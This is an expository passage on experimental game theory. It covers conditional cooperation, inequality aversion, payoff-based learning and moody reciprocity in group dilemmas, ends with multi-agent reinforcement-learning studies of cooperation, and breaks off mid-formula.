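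In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing, so they don't have to guess. An inequality-averse second player will return cooperation, which gives even a selfish first player a reason to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies, by Watabe and colleagues (1996) and Hayashi and colleagues (1998), in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously, and second movers very often cooperated in return. In a larger group, though, first movers would still have to guess what several other people would do.

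People may also fear being let down by a person more than they fear an equal loss from bad luck. Economists call this betrayal aversion, and *Conditional Cooperation and Betrayal Aversion* considers it together with conditional cooperation. It differs from α, which measures a dislike of being behind, whatever the cause. If betrayal doubled that dislike, in effect raising α from 1 to 2, the player in the first table would need to expect 93% of the others to contribute instead of 89%.

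I don't think the Prague experiment rules this out. People in it responded almost identically whether or not the other members had chosen their own contributions, but a contribution table fixes the others' average in advance and so removes the risk of being let down.

### How contributions fall, round by round

Suppose each conditional cooperator expects the others to contribute what they did in the last round, and contributes s times the average of those contributions, where s is the matching slope. All the conditional cooperators start at 20 tokens. The table shows what each of them contributes in four kinds of group.

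| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four matchers, s = 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Four matchers, s = 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Three matchers, s = 1, and a free-rider | 20 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Three matchers, s = 0.9, and a free-rider | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

In the third row, each matcher sees contributions of 20, 20 and 0, which average 13.3. In the next round it sees 13.3, 13.3 and 0, and so on. In general, contributions shrink each round by a factor of

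s × (1 − k/(n − 1)).

Either free-riders or imperfect matching alone is therefore enough to bring cooperation down. In the last row, the free-rider accounts for about four fifths of the decline. Imperfect matching would lower contributions as much as one free-rider in a group of four if the slope were 0.67, and more if the slope were lower. Group size changes only the free-rider's effect. One free-rider among 31 perfect matchers lowers contributions by about 3% a round, while a slope of 0.9 lowers them by 10% a round in a group of any size.

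Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline in cooperation to imperfect matching, meaning that many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. They conclude that neither changing beliefs nor differences between people's preferences drive the decline. In the second row of the table, beliefs fall only because contributions were lower than everyone expected. Even a group with no selfish members could end up free-riding.

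Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't produce imperfect matching so easily. If the other three players each give 10, a player with a β above 0.6 gives exactly 10 and anyone with a lower β gives nothing. But the others' contributions could also average 10 if they gave 0, 10 and 20. In that case, the player with α = 1 and β = 0.8 gives nothing, because it too strongly dislikes earning less than the free-rider. People who know only the average may hedge by giving an amount in between. Some imperfect matching would then be a response to suspected free-riders, and the two causes would be harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests.

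Perfect matching also predicts a much faster decline than experiments show. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined 237 public goods games and found that average contributions started at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, contributions are still about 27% in round ten, whereas three perfect matchers and a free-rider who started from 49% would be down to about 1%. To fit the observed rate, the matchers would have to lower their expectations each round by only about a fifth of the gap between what they expected and what the others gave.

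Real contribution tables don't imply that contributions will fall all the way to zero, either. In the Prague experiment, where m was 0.75, the average slope of 0.495 and the average contribution of 3.9 out of 10 tokens imply that people gave about 1.4 tokens on average even when the others gave nothing. A group whose members all followed this average pattern would settle at about 2.8 tokens each. For contributions to go lower, people would have to become less willing to give even when they expected the same amount from others. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, stating in its subtitle that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline.

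### Do people simply learn what pays?

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, offer a simpler account. Many people start out unsure or mistaken about what earns the most, contribute an intermediate amount, and move towards free-riding as they see their earnings. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* points out that both accounts involve learning. Disappointed matchers learn about the other players, while confused players learn about the game.

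Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared how well different behavioural rules explained play when participants received different amounts of information. The rule that explained play best was one in which players try to increase their own income. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the researchers made the consequences of cooperating clearer, and any social preferences they found were more antisocial than prosocial.

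Burton-Chellew and West then looked for a prediction on which the two accounts differ. A player can learn from its earnings only if its own contribution visibly affects them. They measure this by the share of a player's possible range of payoffs that is under its own control:

(1 − m) / (1 − m + m(n − 1)).

With m = 0.4, this is 43% in a group of three, 33% in a group of four and 12% in a group of 12. In the group of 12, the effect of what the others happen to contribute far outweighs the effect of one's own choice. Trial-and-error learning should therefore be slower in larger groups and when m is higher.

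*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* tests for learning in people who could not have been matching anyone, because they didn't know that other people's contributions affected their returns. Participants put virtual money into a "black box" and saw what came back, without knowing the formula. With three players and m = 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With 12 players, or with m = 0.8, contributions finished at just over 50%. The paper reports some learning even in those conditions, where learning was harder, and also when the other players were computers that contributed at random.

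The 237 ordinary games, with 17,940 participants, showed the same pattern. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and at lower marginal returns. A player's degree of control predicted how fast contributions fell better than group size and marginal return did as separate variables.

The effect of m counts less against conditional cooperation than the effect of group size does. Fehr and Schmidt would also expect the effect of m, because when m is higher, a lower β is enough to make someone contribute, so groups should contain fewer free-riders and tolerate more of them. Matching predicts only a modest effect of group size. If a quarter of each group are free-riders and the rest match perfectly, contributions fall by 33% a round with four players and 27% with 12, and by more than 25% however large the group is. People who care about the total benefit might also keep contributing for longer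 in large groups, where each token produces more at the same m, but that is a different motive from matching.

The effect of information also favours learning. Contributions generally fell faster when players could see what their group-mates earned, and the player's control over its own payoff then mattered less. Someone who understands the game can already work out those earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should change nothing. (It might still make a free-rider's lead harder to ignore.)

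Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games in which m was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. People started by contributing only 66%. Some of this shortfall is surely confusion, but fear of falling behind can also cause it. With m = 1.2, each contributed token earns its owner a net 0.2. A player with α = 1 and β = 0, who minds being behind but not being ahead, would still hold back if they expected more than a fifth of the others to give nothing. If the player also minded being ahead, with β = 0.8, and the rest gave as much as the player did, that share would have to be above 56%.

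Learning from one's own earnings probably doesn't fully explain the decline. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt list, with m = 0.75, players controlled only 10% of their payoff range in groups of four and 4% in groups of ten. In the final round, 57% of them gave nothing, so the average contribution was at most 43%. In the black box, contributions ended above 50% at a similar level of control. The comparison is rough because the players in the listed experiment knew the rules and knew that the game was ending.

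Experiments could better separate matching from payoff learning by holding the other players' contributions constant. If a player's group-mates each contribute 10 tokens every round, a matcher has no reason to change, but a payoff learner should gradually give less. Hiding earnings while showing contributions would also help, because a matcher could still react to free-riders, while a payoff learner would have much less information to learn from. Experimenters could also ask players every round what they expect others to give, since a player who gives less while expecting as much as before cannot be responding to disappointment.

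The most useful test would group four people who have already been shown to match others' contributions, and tell them that everyone in the group does this. On Fehr and Schmidt's account, they would be right to expect each other to contribute, and that expectation can keep contributions high indefinitely, provided that they match fully. If people are only learning which choices earn them more, one of them will eventually give less, notice that doing so earned more, and do it again.

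## How do people play round after round in groups of three or more?

When people give less, they are reacting to the previous round, whether because others have disappointed them or because they are learning which choices earn them more. In a game with only two actions, experimenters can easily record these reactions by counting how often players cooperate after each combination of their own last action and the others' last actions. They can then compare the counts with tit-for-tat and similar strategies.

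As before, calculations without a named source are original.

### Pairs recover and larger groups don't

*Models of social behaviour based on game theory* (Grujić, 2012) reports an experiment in which 228 volunteers in Madrid played 100 rounds in groups of two, three, four or five. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and their choice applied to the whole group. For each other member who cooperated, a player received 7 points for cooperating or 10 for defecting. Players received nothing for members who defected, whatever they chose themselves. This is a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more than cooperating only if somebody else cooperates. The participants knew roughly how long the session would last but not how many rounds there would be.

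In half of the sessions, the computer occasionally changed someone's action, mainly to create rounds in which nearly everyone cooperated, which would otherwise have been rare. Participants knew this could happen and that at least 85% of their choices would stand. Grujić found that the changes did not noticeably affect the results.

First-round cooperation was about 60% or higher and hardly depended on group size. It then declined in groups of three, four and five, as contributions usually do in public goods games. In pairs it also fell for about 20 rounds, but then rose steadily to above 80%. Grujić thinks nobody had reported this rise before because earlier experiments were too short; one that lasted 12 rounds showed only the initial fall.

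The larger groups had more money at stake because each player's points came from more partners. A fully cooperative round earned each member 14 cents in a pair and 28 cents in a group of five, and a player who defected alone gained an extra 6 cents or 12 cents. The extra gain was the same fraction of the cooperative payoff in both cases, so if one defection would end cooperation for good, defecting is unprofitable at any group size once the continuation probability is above 0.3. A threat of retaliation too weak to deter a selfish player therefore can't explain why the larger groups failed.

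### With the key payoffs held constant

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, designed their experiment to separate two reasons a larger group might cooperate less. A defector may gain more relative to what it stands to lose, or it may be harder to trust that everyone will cooperate. They removed the first reason by making payoffs depend on the share of the other players who cooperate. In the basic version, whatever the size of the group, everyone earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, while a lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator earns 6.

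In an experiment in Düsseldorf, 142 participants each played 21 games in changing groups of two, three, four, six or nine. They could switch actions at any moment and saw what share of their group was cooperating. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. In the three of six sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, cooperation fell with every increase in group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. A regression estimates an average drop of 4.7 percentage points for each additional player.

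So larger groups cooperate less even when the key payoffs stay the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, the risk that at least one other player will not cooperate. They compare always defecting with cooperating until someone defects, which is the calculation that applied to strict threshold tit-for-tat. With the basic payoffs, cooperating first is worthwhile if

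p^(n−1) > (1 − w)/w,

where p is the chance that any given other player also starts by cooperating. The software recorded actions every tenth of a second, which makes w about 0.998. People take longer than that to notice a defection and respond, so the table also shows the result for a delay of one second.

| Players | Chance needed, response in 0.1 seconds | Chance needed, response in 1 second |
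|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

The theory predicts the right direction but is a poor guide to how much groups cooperate. It implies that a group of four should try to cooperate if each member thinks the others are at least 26% likely to do so. That threshold is low, yet groups of four rarely achieved full cooperation. For the Madrid game with an average of 100 rounds, the threshold is zero for a pair, less than 1% for a group of three and 16% for a group of five. The theory therefore can't explain why groups of three in Madrid behaved like groups of five.

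The effect of group size also depends on the payoffs. When a lone defector earned 22 instead of 18, Martínez-Martínez and Normann found no significant effect. That may partly be because even pairs cooperated less in this version, which left less room for cooperation to fall further. When a lone cooperator earned 2 instead of 6, the effect was smaller than in the basic version but still significant. With only three sessions for each type of action, the significance tests are somewhat fragile, although a fall from 57% to 13% is large enough to be convincing without much statistical support.

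In the other three sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Cooperation was much lower than in the two-action sessions, and each additional player reduced it by only about one point. Small steps might have let players build trust gradually, but too few were willing to raise their own level and wait for the others to follow. Graded contributions made it easier for reciprocators to spread in Takezawa and Price's evolutionary model, but they didn't help the Düsseldorf players.

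The two experiments also differ in the group size at which cooperation broke down. In Düsseldorf, groups of three learned to cooperate. Their cooperation rate was 45 points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven, compared with a rise of 29 points in pairs, while groups of four or more did not improve. In Madrid, cooperation broke down even in groups of three. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that the Düsseldorf players started again with new partners every minute or so, whereas a Madrid group that had fallen into defection had to restore cooperation without a fresh start.

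Larger groups do not always contribute less. In public goods experiments that Martínez-Martínez and Normann review, Diederich and colleagues (2016) compared groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the marginal return was low and less when it was high. At a fixed marginal return, each contribution has a larger total benefit in a larger group, which can offset the greater risk that someone will free-ride.

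### What people do after cooperating and after defecting

The clearest description of how people respond to the previous round comes from experiments on networks, where players have overlapping sets of neighbours instead of separate groups. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13 × 13 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had eight neighbours. The payoffs were the same as in the later Madrid groups, and players again chose a single action that applied to all their neighbours. After each round they saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

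The same people played three times. In the first run, with fixed neighbours, cooperation started above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds. In the second, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's positions after every round, and cooperation stayed at around 20%. In the third, neighbours were fixed again, and cooperation started at 32% and fell to about 20%.

Most players were moody conditional cooperators, who respond to their neighbours' cooperation mainly when they themselves cooperated in the previous round. The coexistence paper by Grujić and colleagues gives the fitted lines for the two runs with fixed neighbours.

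| | If no neighbours cooperated | If half did | If all did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, after cooperating | 44% | 52% | 60% |
| First run, after defecting | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Third run, after cooperating | 34% | 66% | 98% |
| Third run, after defecting | 21% | 21% | 21% |

By the third run, players who had cooperated responded much more strongly to their neighbours. The lines after defection are flat because the model requires it, although the data suggest a slight downward slope. For their simulations, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, used a fit that includes it. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated, a moody player cooperates with probability

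0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating, and 0.15 − 0.10x after defecting.

Players who have just defected cooperate only 5% of the time when they see all their neighbours cooperating, and seem to be taking advantage of them.

Some of this apparent moodiness could come from pooling data from people who differ in how often they cooperate. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20%, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. A player who has just cooperated is probably from the more cooperative half, so players cooperate 68% of the time after cooperating and 32% after defecting. Differences between people can therefore create a gap between the two lines, but they don't so easily explain why one line rises and the other doesn't.

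The later experiment in groups of two to five addresses part of this problem. Grujić found the moody pattern at every group size, and also fitted a statistical model that allowed people to differ in how readily they cooperated. They differed widely in this, but much less in how strongly they reciprocated after cooperating. The model predicted people's choices from the previous round, and adding the round before that did not significantly improve its predictions.

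### The same decline on a larger network

In the 2010 experiment, players copied their most successful neighbour no more often than expected by chance, and nobody claimed in the questionnaires to have done so. Many theorists had expected networks to help cooperation through such copying, which can let cooperators on a grid form clusters, earn more than the defectors around them, and spread.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in Zaragoza, also in 2012. According to Grujić, 625 people played on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and another 604 played on an irregular network where each had 2 to 16. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) uses the same data and reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

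We would expect moody players to behave like this, because their rule ignores how much their neighbours earn. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players who followed the fitted rules, both on several kinds of network and in a population with no network. The average level of cooperation depended only on the mix of player types, though the structure of the network did affect who earned how much.

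### Why moody players lose cooperation without any free-riders

In the earlier examples, contributions fell because the group contained a free-rider or because people gave a little less than the others. Moody players don't need either. Suppose everyone in a very large population follows the formula used in the simulations, and a share c cooperated in the last round. The share who cooperate next is then

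(0.38 + 0.62c)c + (0.15 − 0.10c)(1 − c).

If cooperation starts at 60%, it falls to 49%, 38%, 31% and 26% over the next four rounds, and settles at 21%. Full cooperation would last, since 0.38 + 0.62 is 1, but any lapse grows. If cooperation starts at 95%, it falls slowly at first, to 92% and then 88%, but reaches 54% by the seventh round. A population in which everyone is willing to reciprocate can therefore lose most of its cooperation because one person in 20 didn't cooperate at the start.

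Small groups have a better chance of sustaining cooperation. For example, players who cooperated in the last round might do so again 97% of the time if all the others cooperated too and 42% of the time if none did, with the chance rising linearly in between. After defecting, they might return to cooperation 20% of the time. In the long run, such players would cooperate 61% of the time in pairs, 49% in groups of three and 34% in very large groups. Pairs do better because both players sometimes happen to cooperate at once and then usually continue, which almost never happens with everyone in a large group.

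The Madrid pairs were also more forgiving. Grujić reports that they returned to cooperation a little less than half the time after defecting, much more often than members of larger groups did. Raising the return rate in the example from 20% to 45% makes pairs cooperate 85% of the time, close to the rate in the experiment, and very large groups 69% of the time. So in the example, being less forgiving reduces cooperation in large groups more than size alone does. People may well be less forgiving in a large group because one person's cooperation is less likely to be reciprocated there, but the data don't show why.

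### Do the different types earn the same?

In the 2010 experiment's first run with fixed neighbours, 125 of the 169 players were moody, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. In the last run, 91 were moody, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. In a four-player experiment that Grujić and colleagues cite, Kurzban and Houser (2005) also sorted most people into defectors, cooperators and reciprocators, but did not check whether a player's own last action affected the next one.

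In both experiments, the researchers concluded that the types earned about the same. If so, nobody would gain much by changing type, and the mix might be an evolutionary equilibrium. But Grujić's thesis reports that in all three grid experiments it compares, players who cooperated more earned significantly less. For the 2010 experiment, the fitted slope implies that someone who cooperated in 10% of rounds would out-earn someone who cooperated in 35% by about 16% of average earnings. Differences of that size might be hard to see in a rough comparison between types, but they are large enough for evolution to act on.

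Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez use a Markov chain to study whether the three types could coexist if the successful ones became more common. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next round depend only on what happened in the last one. With two players, a round has four possible outcomes: both cooperate, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The players' rules give the probability of moving from one outcome to another. After enough rounds, each outcome occurs a steady share of the time. Multiplying each outcome's payoff by its share and adding the results gives a player's average earnings.

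For example, suppose two moody players who have just cooperated do so again 80% of the time if the other cooperated and 40% if the other defected. After defecting, they cooperate 20% of the time. In the long run, both cooperate in 14% of rounds, exactly one does in 36%, and neither does in 50%. Each player averages 2.77 points a round.

Suppose "mostly cooperators" cooperate 83% of the time and "mostly defectors" 17% of the time, whatever the other player does. The same method gives the average points per round for every pairing.

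| | Against a mostly cooperator | Against a mostly defector | Against a moody player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperator | 6.23 | 1.28 | 3.21 |
| Mostly defector | 7.88 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| Moody player | 7.24 | 1.56 | 2.77 |

Defectors do best against cooperators and against other defectors, but cooperators do best against moody players, because their steady cooperation keeps the moody players cooperating. This lets all three types survive together. If a type grows when it earns more than the population average, the population can balance at about 11% cooperators, 39% defectors and 50% moody players, with each type earning 2.79 points. A population that starts near this mix moves towards it, but one that starts elsewhere can end up with only defectors.

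With three or four players, the method is the same but the chain has eight or 16 possible outcomes. Grujić and colleagues still found points at which all three types coexist, but fewer starting points led to them as groups grew. They found no such point for groups of five, and proved that none exists in the limit of very large groups, because one player's steadiness there has no effect on how often the others cooperate. Cooperators therefore lose their only advantage. They and the defectors face the same level of cooperation, so the defectors always earn more.

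### What the mismatch with the experiments means

The data do not show the predicted limit. Players on the grid had eight neighbours each, well beyond the size at which the model allows the three types to coexist, yet all three were present. Grujić then ran the experiment with groups of two to five to look for a change in behaviour, and moody players were still the majority in groups of five.

The model rules out coexistence of the three types in large groups, but some versions allow a population made up only of moody players. Grujić notes that the groups may have been close to that, since few people always defected and even fewer always cooperated. The grid experiment is harder to reconcile with the model because it had a large minority of defectors, and their number grew between the first and last runs.

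The two-player example also uses rounded values. With the values fitted to either run of the grid experiment, the two-player model has no point of coexistence. Grujić and colleagues checked that replacing moody players with ordinary conditional cooperators changes the numbers but not the overall pattern, so moodiness doesn't cause the disagreement.

The mismatch probably arises because the model's process didn't produce the mix of types in the laboratory. Participants arrive with habits from elsewhere and play for an hour or so, whereas the model describes where a population would end up if it played only this game and more successful types displaced the others over a long time. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about whether people are moody, but it suggests that payoffs within the game don't explain why some people cooperate conditionally while others defect.

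### A learner that never looks at the others

Moody conditional cooperation describes how people behave but doesn't explain why anyone would follow such an odd rule. Several researchers have proposed that people are learning from their own results rather than following this rule. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) makes this case for the network experiments. Ezaki and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed how a very simple learner could produce the pattern.

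Their learner has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the payoff it considers good enough. If its payoff is above A, it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, and if the payoff is below A, less likely. The strength of the adjustment is

s = tanh(h × (payoff − A)),

where h measures how sensitive the learner is, and tanh is a function that keeps s between −1 and 1. After the learner has cooperated, its new probability of cooperating is

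- p + (1 − p)s if s is positive or zero
- p + ps if s is negative.

After it has defected, the new probability is

- p − ps if s is positive or zero
- p − (1 − p)s if s is negative.

The learner also occasionally takes the opposite action to the one it selected. It has no information about what the others did, so it can't follow a rule such as tit-for-tat.

In a group of four with Axelrod's payoffs, each player earns the average of its payoffs against the other three. Consider a learner with probability of cooperating p = 0.6, aspiration A = 0.5 and h = 0.4. If it cooperates and two of the others do too, it earns (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2 points, 1.5 above its aspiration. Then s = tanh(0.4 × 1.5) = 0.54, and p rises to 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.54 = 0.81. If it defects while the same two cooperate, it earns (5 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.67 points, so s = 0.85 and p falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.09.

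| Others who cooperated | Next chance of cooperating, after cooperating | Next chance of cooperating, after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 68% | 22% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 90% | 3% |

In this moody pattern, the learner looks like a conditional cooperator after it cooperates, because cooperation pays better when others cooperate too. After defecting, it looks like an exploiter, because defection also pays better when others cooperate. Mutual defection satisfies the learner too, since its aspiration is below the 1 point it would get if everyone defected, so a group of such learners has trouble getting out of it.

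Ezaki and colleagues report that such learners can reproduce both ordinary and moody conditional cooperation, in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and in separate groups and on networks. They liken the resulting behaviour to a noisy version of a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then never cooperates again. The learner defects because the outcome is good enough, not because it intends to retaliate.

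### Testing the learning account on people

Horita and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the idea with participants who played a repeated multi-player prisoner's dilemma or a repeated public goods game. In earlier experiments, players who had just defected hardly responded to the others' cooperation, or responded to it by cooperating less. In this study, players' own last actions affected how much they cooperated overall in both games, but barely changed how strongly they responded to the others.

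Horita and colleagues found that the learning models described the data about as accurately as a moody rule fitted directly to it, even though the learning models ignore the others' actions. The data therefore didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The parallel lines don't quite fit the learning account, because in the table above, a learner that has just defected becomes less likely to cooperate when more of the others cooperate. But in real play, learners don't all start at 60%. Someone in a cooperative group has probably earned well from cooperating in the past and may still be likely to cooperate, even just after a defection. Pooling players from more and less cooperative groups could therefore turn the falling line into a rising one. Testing whether this happened would require a comparison within each group.

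Reshuffling neighbours should be a better test. An aspiration learner doesn't notice whether its neighbours have changed, so it should show the moody pattern either way, whereas someone deliberately reciprocating has no reason to respond to people who have just been replaced. The existing results conflict. In the 2010 experiment, players behaved very differently when their neighbours changed every round, and the researchers took this as a sign of reciprocity. But Grujić also analysed an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, in which players on a small grid either kept their neighbours or got new ones every round, and found the same moody response in both conditions. That comparison is cleaner because the two conditions used different people, none of whom had played before, while participants in the 2010 experiment had already played 47 rounds when the reshuffling began.

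*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014), subtitled "Conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance", compares the same three grid experiments. Payoff irrelevance in this sense doesn't necessarily count against a theory in which people learn from payoffs, because copying a neighbour who earns more is a different process from repeating an action that satisfied you. People could ignore their neighbours' earnings while still reacting to their own.

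A more direct experiment would add the same number of points to every payoff. A moody player that responds only to the others' actions should behave as before, but a learner with a fixed aspiration would be satisfied with almost any payoff. With 3 extra points, the learner in the example would earn 3 points as the only cooperator, and its probability of cooperating would rise from 60% to 90% instead of falling to 48%. If people's aspirations adjusted quickly to the higher payoffs, the difference between the two kinds of player would fade, so the first few rounds would be the most informative.

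Learning from payoffs can't fully explain this behavior either. People who fill in a contribution table get no payoff between rows, so those who match the others' contributions must already have that tendency. Learning could then produce the moodiness, as players whose defections have brought good payoffs stop responding to what the rest of the group does.

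## Can reinforcement-learning agents learn reciprocity in a group?

The aspiration learner responds only to whether its last payoff was good enough. Most reinforcement-learning programs instead try to maximize their total reward over many rounds. Such an agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more. It could in principle discover that contributing now leads others to contribute later, but agents that learn side by side, each for its own reward, often end up defecting.

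As before, calculations without a named source are original.

### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Untrained agents act more or less at random and ignore what the others did. In the four-player pot with m = 0.4, an agent with such partners loses 0.6 for each token it contributes and gains nothing later, so every agent learns to contribute less. An agent would gain from contributing if its partners already responded by contributing more, but they have little reason to learn to do so as long as nobody else's contributions depend on theirs.

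Reciprocity is hard to learn even when partners do respond to an agent's behavior. An agent that defects gains at once but loses only in later rounds, as several other players respond. Those players are also changing their own policies, so what the agent has learned about them may already be out of date.

Memory of the last round doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent sees both players' last actions, yet standard training still leads to mutual defection. They argue that an agent tends to defect as long as it sees a chance of exploiting its partner or being exploited. They therefore had each agent imagine the last round repeating for several steps, so that one-sided exploitation no longer looked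 like a stable source of reward. With this change, pairs of agents learned to cooperate.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of deep-learning agents in such dilemmas. Two agents, each with its own neural network, moved around a small grid and treated each other as part of the environment. No single action meant "cooperate" or "defect", so they had to learn how to do either. In the game Gathering, they earned a point for each apple they collected. They could also fire a beam, and an agent that was hit twice was removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no points, but removing it let the shooter collect apples without competition.

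After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and much less where they were plentiful, so defection was not inevitable. Surprisingly, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In the theory of repeated games, giving more weight to the future makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only against a partner that will retaliate. In Gathering, removing the rival meant giving up some reward now for more later, so agents that valued the future more had more reason to do it.

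In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and earned more if they were close together when one of them caught it. Larger neural networks led to less defection in Wolfpack but more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues think this is because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, whereas in Gathering, aiming a beam is harder to learn than picking apples. So how much agents cooperate can depend on which behaviour is easier to learn, as well as on the payoffs.

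Agents can contribute at a high rate without reciprocating. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) had five agents play a public goods game using Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't reciprocate. But when a contribution cost 1 and returned 0.9 to every player, they contributed about 85% of the time under some settings. With accurate estimates and the same amount of random exploration, they would have contributed about 45% of the time. They probably happened to contribute while most of the others did, earned well, and rarely found out that defecting would have earned 0.1 more. To tell whether agents reciprocate, researchers have to check how they respond when another agent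 defects.

### How closely the partners have to match

Suppose only one player is learning and its n − 1 partners already reciprocate. Each partner changes its contribution by s, the matching slope, for every unit change in the average of the other players' last contributions. How large must s be for contributing to increase the learner's payoff?

If the learner contributes one extra unit in a single round, its payoff in that round falls by 1 − m. Each partner sees the others' average contribution rise by 1/(n − 1) and contributes s/(n − 1) more in the next round, so together the partners add s units.

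In the round after that, the learner is back at its usual contribution, but the partners are still responding to each other. Each of them has seen n − 2 fellow partners raise their contributions, so the total increase is now s times s(n − 2)/(n − 1). This echo continues, and it changes by the factor s(n − 2)/(n − 1) every round. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the learner gets back

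m × ws / (1 − ws(n − 2)/(n − 1)).

Contributing pays if this is greater than 1 − m, which means that

s > (1 − m) / (w × [m + (1 − m)(n − 2)/(n − 1)]).

With n = 4, m = 0.4 and w = 0.9, the slope s has to be above 5/6, or about 0.83, for the learner to gain from contributing an extra unit. At s = 5/6, the first response is worth 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 units, and each later one is half the one before, for a total of 1.5 units. The learner gets back 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 units, which equals the net cost of the extra unit. Half of that return comes from the responses after the first.

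| Players | Slope needed with m fixed at 0.4 | Slope needed with total return (n × m) fixed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not a dilemma | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.73 | Above 1 |
| 32 | 0.68 | Above 1 |

When m is fixed, larger groups need slightly less matching, because each partner responds more to the other matchers and the effect of a contribution lasts longer. When the total return is fixed instead, contributing is not worthwhile in a group of eight even with perfect matching. In very large groups, the condition becomes s > (1 − m)/w, which is the earlier formula for the share of perfect matchers in a large group, with s in place of that share.

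In the standard four-player game, people don't match others' contributions closely enough for a selfish learner to gain by contributing. An extra unit would cost the learner 0.6 and bring back 0.26 if the others responded with the average slope of about 0.5 from the Prague contribution tables. If the marginal return m were 0.75, as in that experiment, a slope of 0.30 would be enough in a group of four. A selfish learner could therefore end up contributing or free-riding among the same people, depending on the marginal return.

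The calculation also assumes that the learner can detect its partners' response. At the critical slope, each of the three partners adds only 0.28 units in the next round, and their random exploration could easily hide this increase.

### Building tit-for-tat into a learning agent

Researchers can avoid waiting for reciprocity to emerge by designing some agents to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for two-player games in which cooperation is a whole course of behaviour, so an agent can't simply copy its partner's last move. Their agent works as follows:

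1. Before play, pairs of agents train in two ways. One pair learns a selfish policy, with each agent maximising its own reward. The other learns a cooperative policy, with each maximising the sum of both rewards.
2. The agent begins with the cooperative policy. When its partner does something that this policy would not have done, the agent estimates how much the partner gains from it, using learned values or simulated continuations of the game.
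3. It adds these gains to a running debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the partner's gain. It then returns to cooperation.

In Coins, one of the test games, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that other agent loses 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent achieved nearly perfect cooperation, and a selfish learner that trained with it learned to cooperate.

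The method requires an agent to see what its partner does and predict the consequences. The same two researchers removed this requirement in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). The later agent uses the same two policies but looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above

T = (1 − α) × (reward if both cooperate) + α × (reward if only it cooperates),

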